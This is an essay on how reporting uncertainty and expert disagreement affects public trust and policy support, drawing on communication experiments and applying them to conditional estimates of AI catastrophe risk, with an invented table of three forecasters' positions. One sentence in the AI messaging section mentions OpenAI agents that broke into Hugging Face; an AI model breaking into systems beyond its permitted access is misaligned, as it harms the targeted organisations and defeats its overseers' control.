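*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with nearly 39,000 participants. In each experiment, some people read a message that expressed uncertainty about a scientific claim and others read a version that didn't. An effect counts as negative if the uncertainty made people believe the message less, find it less credible or be less willing to follow its advice.

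| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Effects in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A range or a probability | Positive or none |
| Consensus | Scientists or studies disagree | Negative or none |
| Deficient | Much remains unknown | Mixed |
| Scientific | Today's best knowledge may change | Mixed, from few experiments |

Showing disagreement had a negative effect in 17 of the 48 publications and a positive overall effect in none. A conditional report doesn't have to show disagreement. Carlsmith's estimate is one person's work, and the LEAP panel's median risks of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress don't show disagreement among the panelists. Readers see a dispute only when a report shows that experts weight the premises differently or give different estimates for the same premise.

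Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that the harm is modest. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 71 experiments and measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Disagreement lowered attitudes by 0.12 and had no significant effect on credibility or on what people intended to do. If 50% of people who saw no dispute favored a policy, an effect of 0.12 would mean that roughly 45% of those who saw one favored it. Ranges and probabilities lowered attitudes by 0.15, which contradicts the earlier review, but only three experiments measured this.

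Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of the studies used invented communicators, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to a scientist or company they already distrust.

Whether uncertainty is expressed in words or numbers can affect how much readers trust a report. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, some also saw a range, and others saw a sentence warning that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. The sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.75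 standard deviations and trust in the report's writers by 0.28. The range had no significant effect on either.

The table gives the combined results of four such experiments, with 4,249 participants in all.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Change in trust in the number (d) | Change in trust in the source (d) |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| An explicit sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

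The team then tested a live article on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Adding a range to the unemployment rate made the figure seem less certain but no less trustworthy. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for Covid-19 statistics. In a survey of 10,519 people, a range slightly reduced trust in the number and left trust in the source unchanged.

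These results are a reason to prefer numbers to phrases such as "uncertain likelihood", which the *International AI Safety Report* uses for loss of control. However, the ranges in the experiments were fairly narrow and concerned facts about the present. The range on the BBC website ran from 3.7% to 4.1%. Doubling the width of a range made little difference in one of the experiments, but a risk estimate that runs from zero to 99% could well affect audiences differently.

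Trust also depends on whether the experts express the uncertainty together. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes research on a supposed link between aluminum and Alzheimer's disease. People trusted the source less when half the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all agreed that the matter was uncertain. Vera and Tom agree on all four conditional risks, so they could truthfully sign one statement that gives the four figures and explains that nobody yet knows which case is real. Vera and Lena could not, because they disagree about the figures too.

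### From disagreement to support for action

The best evidence for the worry comes from *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014). In a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, they varied the share of experts who agreed, for example 60%, 80% or 98%. Even a small dissenting minority reduced support for environmental policy. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, which suggests that the public assumes near-unanimity unless told otherwise.

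According to Gustafson and Rice, the average effect of expert agreement on support combines opposite responses from two groups. More agreement increased support only among people who already trusted scientists. It reduced support among those who didn't, the group most in need of persuading, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion.

The finding applies to AI only if people assume that AI experts agree, and they have little reason to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a public debate in which experts' disagreement is already visible and contributes to the public's conflicting attitudes. Reporting dissent in climate science tells many readers something new and unwelcome, whereas in AI it would often explain a dispute they have already heard about. Explaining a known dispute may do less damage than revealing one that readers were unaware of, but nobody seems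 to have compared the two.

The opposite approach is to advertise agreement. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) used a sample of 1,104 Americans to test messages stating that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. In their model, such a message raises people's estimate of how far scientists agree. That makes them more likely to believe that climate change is real, caused by humans and worrying, and these beliefs increase support for public action. If the model is right, news of disagreement should weaken each of these beliefs.

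Experiments, including tests in many countries, have found that consensus messages correct people's beliefs about what scientists think far more than they change support for policy. *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research* (Landrum and Slater) notes that researchers disagree, sometimes vociferously, about how to test these messages. The harm from showing disagreement varies by subject. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) reports an experiment with 2,247 people that found some negative effects of disagreement about climate change but none for the labeling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery.

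### Climate negotiators and conditional forecasts

The nearest thing to a test of conditional reporting took place at COP21, the 2015 climate conference in Paris. For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues recruited 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators. The participants first estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, between 2°C and 3°C, between 3°C and 4°C, or above 4°C, and could assume whatever they liked about emissions after 2030. They then saw the main climate models' predictions for one specific emissions path and gave new probabilities, supposing that the world followed that path.

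Each participant saw one of three charts. The simplest showed the models' average forecast and the range that contained 90% of the forecasts. Another added a dot for each model outside that range, and the most detailed had a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw every model's forecast were more likely to give answers close to the science, except for warming above 4°C. Showing how far the models differed therefore made the forecasts more persuasive to policymakers, who rated the three charts as equally credible. Among 140 MBA students who took the same test, the choice of chart made no significant difference.

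The experiment also suggests that conditions are hard to communicate. About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly and 61% moved toward them, but overall their answers stayed closer to their earlier estimates than to the forecasts. Some may have had good reasons to doubt the models. Negotiators moved less than the other policymakers, and Bosetti and colleagues suggest they may have been wary of departing from their country's position. A minister who reads "10% if progress is rapid" may similarly answer with her own overall view of AI risk.

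All the participants in Paris considered the same emissions path, so the experiment can't show how people compare a mild scenario with a severe one. It measured their beliefs but not their support for action. It also presented disagreement as dots on a chart, which is less personal than two famous scientists contradicting each other.

### Quoting the convenient scenario

Interested parties have exploited disagreement. In *Support for climate policy and societal action*, Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011) cite earlier research showing that organized opponents of climate laws tried to convince the public that climate scientists widely disagreed. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025) applies the consensus model to misinformation instead of the consensus message. Dolan (2025) reports that even brief exposure weakened trust in climate science and sometimes reduced people's willingness to act.

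Readers can also be selective without anyone prompting them. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment in which people learned that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety. Those who already supported vaccines became more supportive, and those who opposed them became less so. A reader who already dismisses AI risk might likewise remember only the 2% from a report that gives both 2% and 10%.

A conditional report gives people who quote selectively more to choose from, including at least one extreme figure. But a single estimate is no safer, as the headlines about Christiano's 10% and the political use of RCP8.5 showed. If a report conceals a dispute, opponents can later publicize both the disagreement and the concealment.

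Some evidence from the pandemic suggests that admitting uncertainty early protects trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people heard a government representative discuss a Covid-19 vaccine and later learned that it worked less well than they had been told. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less when the representative had acknowledged uncertainty at first. Most of the experiments above measured trust immediately after a single message, so they would not have detected this benefit. The benefit could be important for AI, where forecasters have changed their predicted dates by years within a few months.

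### Experiments on messages about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested a conditional report of AI risk or measured whether disagreement among AI experts weakens support for reducing the risk. Researchers have instead varied the subject of the message or the date of the forecast.

The most relevant of these studies varied a premise, the date when transformative AI would arrive. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly changed their support for retraining or a universal basic income. This is mildly reassuring, because if moving the date by 34 years barely affects support for a policy, showing readers that experts disagree about the date may not affect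 it much either. A less reassuring explanation is that people paid little attention to the forecast, in which case careful conditional estimates would be of little use to them.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which participants considered more likely than an existential catastrophe throughout. Since people can evidently worry about several dangers at once, a report may not need to settle which danger should take priority.

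Other tests suggest that much public support for regulating AI doesn't depend on the premises that forecasters dispute. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In the focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most successful argument for safety guardrails began with current problems such as harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and only then raised future catastrophe. It worked with men and women, conservatives and liberals. Focus groups don't reliably measure how many people agree, but they do show that one recommendation can appeal to people for different reasons.

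The only experiments covered here on expert agreement about AI concern its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that consensus messages increased support for AI research indirectly, by making people more hopeful and more favorable toward it. The same may not hold for warnings. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general, although their views of AI scientists are less political. These negative views may matter because, in the environmental experiment, it was distrustful people who reacted badly to near-unanimity.

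A direct test would be fairly simple. One group of participants would read a single overall risk figure, a second would read conditional estimates, and a third would read the same estimates with each expert's weights. Researchers could then ask participants how much they trust the experts and which measures they support, and check a week later whether they can recall the conditions attached to the estimates.

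### What a search for consensus leaves out

Even if showing disagreement reduces support somewhat, hiding it also has drawbacks. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) studied a group of scientists whose task was to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They had to choose between presenting a united position and accurately reporting how much they disagreed, and concern for their credibility and authority influenced their choice. Beatty observes that experts may publicly present a position as one they jointly accept even though it doesn't match what each of them believes.

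A reader who counts the signatures on such a statement as independent judgments will overestimate the evidence behind it. The geneticists and physicists of the 1950s may still have been right to agree on a dose limit, since a limit protects people only if regulators adopt it. But they could have done so without implying that they agreed about the damage from radiation.

Consensus can also remove the most dangerous possibilities from a report. Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues argued this in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), using the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. The projection left out any further rapid acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists didn't understand the process well enough to agree on a figure. The 59 centimeters was therefore a conditional estimate, but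 a coastal planner could easily mistake it for the worst case. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted the IPCC to describe the range of its authors' views and where they disagreed.

A consensus on AI risk would face the same problem, since the disputed possibilities are also the ones with the worst outcomes. For example, many forecasters think superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon after the first Automated Coder, while others expect it to. If a panel includes only what all its members accept, its report will omit that possibility, although nobody has shown that it is impossible.

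In *Keep it complex*, the science policy researcher Andy Stirling (2010) argued that governments press experts for a single definitive answer partly because it lets them present a political choice as a scientific one. He wanted advice to be "plural and conditional", with experts setting out several reasonable conclusions and stating which assumptions, values and questions lead to each. He gave the example of studies of the damage caused by different energy sources. Each study looked precise, but their results varied so much that a government could use them to justify very different rankings of those sources.

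Under Stirling's proposal, a minister who chose to prepare only for slow AI progress would have to defend that choice in public. She might prefer a single number, because she could use it to defend herself if things went wrong. Officials also have limited time, and a report with a dozen conclusions lets them pick the one that suits them, as a lobbyist would. The proposal is most convincing when the report narrows the conclusions to a few that would lead to different decisions.

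### Whether conditions remove value judgments

The philosopher Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) defends cautious reporting on different grounds. According to that ideal, scientists shouldn't let moral or political values affect which findings they accept. The standard objection is that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A toxicologist might reasonably want less evidence before calling a chemical dangerous than before calling it safe.

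Betz answered that scientists can usually hedge to avoid deciding how much evidence is enough. They can report that something is possible, give a range, or say what follows if an assumption is true, until they reach a statement that nobody can reasonably doubt. For example, they would have to decide how much evidence is enough before saying "AI will cause a catastrophe", but they only need to report a survey correctly to say "Forecasters who suppose rapid progress give a median risk of 10%". Policymakers can then decide how much risk to accept.

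The reply is that choosing the hedges is itself a value judgment. Katie Steele made a version of this argument a year earlier in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012). Advisers often have to translate their beliefs into a coarser, standard scale. The IPCC, for instance, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. A scientist whose estimate is around 60% to 70% has to decide whether to use the word, and a sensible decision depends on whether overstating or understating the danger would do more harm.

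Conditional reports involve similar choices. Someone has to decide which premises deserve a scenario, where slow progress ends and moderate progress begins, and whether to count a takeover that people survive. A range wide enough to be beyond doubt may be useless, as zero to 99% would be, but a narrower range has some chance of being wrong.

Betz is right that experts who state their findings conditionally have one less large judgment to make, because they don't have to treat a disputed premise as settled before they can say anything. The remaining judgments are smaller and easier to see. A reader can notice that the LEAP summary leaves out the moderate scenario and ask for it, but can't tell what went into a single overall figure.

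### One sentence that many could sign

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that showed no disagreement among its signatories. Hoes and Gilardi quote it as saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

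They could all sign because the sentence contains no probability, date, cause or policy. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% can agree with it, and so can someone who puts the risk at 1%, since a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million expected deaths.

Field's survey shows the same pattern. In it, 77% of respondents wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

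*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of 89 people at an event at Harvard University, shows that people can agree AI risk is a priority even as their estimates of it diverge. Of those who answered both before and after the event, 96% agreed afterward at least somewhat that AI risk should be a global priority. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. The only self-described experts who changed their estimates lowered them, but there were few experts in the survey. The 96% is also weak evidence about the wider public, because people who attend such an event are already interested in the subject. A national poll had found 70% agreement.

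Beatty's complaint doesn't quite apply to the 2023 statement, because signatories could believe every word of it. But readers could easily assume that hundreds of experts consider extinction probable or want the same policies. "Mitigating" covers both a ban on superintelligence and a company's plan to build it carefully, and the signatories included supporters of each. The statement could put the subject on governments' agendas, but a minister drafting a law would learn almost nothing from it.

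### Agreement on action with the disagreement attached

Experts can report a shared recommendation and their separate reasons in one document. Similarly, when the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates, it announces one decision and publishes how each member voted, along with the arguments on both sides. Borrowers and banks act on the decision even when the vote is close. The comparison is imperfect because the committee has legal power to set the rate, while a panel assessing AI risk can only advise.

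The invented forecasters Vera, Tom and Lena could list several measures against AI risk and say which ones each supports. Vera and Lena both put the risk of catastrophe at 23.1%, and Tom puts it at 6.25%. Suppose they agree on what each measure would cost and achieve, and therefore on how high the risk must be to justify it.

| Invented measure | Justified if the risk is above | Vera | Tom | Lena |
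|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety tests | 5% | For | For | For |
| A limit on the largest training runs | 10% | For | Against | For |
| A complete halt to training | 25% | Against | Against | Against |

The three experts agree on two of the three measures, although their estimates differ by a factor of almost four. A summary could begin with the safety tests, which all three support, and then give the conditional estimates for readers who want to know why. This order fits the experimental evidence fairly well, because readers would see a joint statement and precise figures before any dispute.

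The estimates also show that the agreement would end if takeoff turned out to be slow. Tom's estimate would fall to about 4.4%, and he would no longer support the safety tests or the limit on training runs. Vera's would fall to 7%, so she would keep the tests but drop the limit. Lena's would be 16%, and she would keep both. A report that printed only the unanimous recommendation would leave the minister unprepared for her advisers to disagree.

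This format can't create agreement where the experts disagree about the action itself. In the example, the only action they disagree about is the limit on training runs. Real experts disagree about the largest decisions, such as whether to stop building more capable systems. On those decisions, a panel can only tell the minister how the experts are split and which premises lie behind the split.
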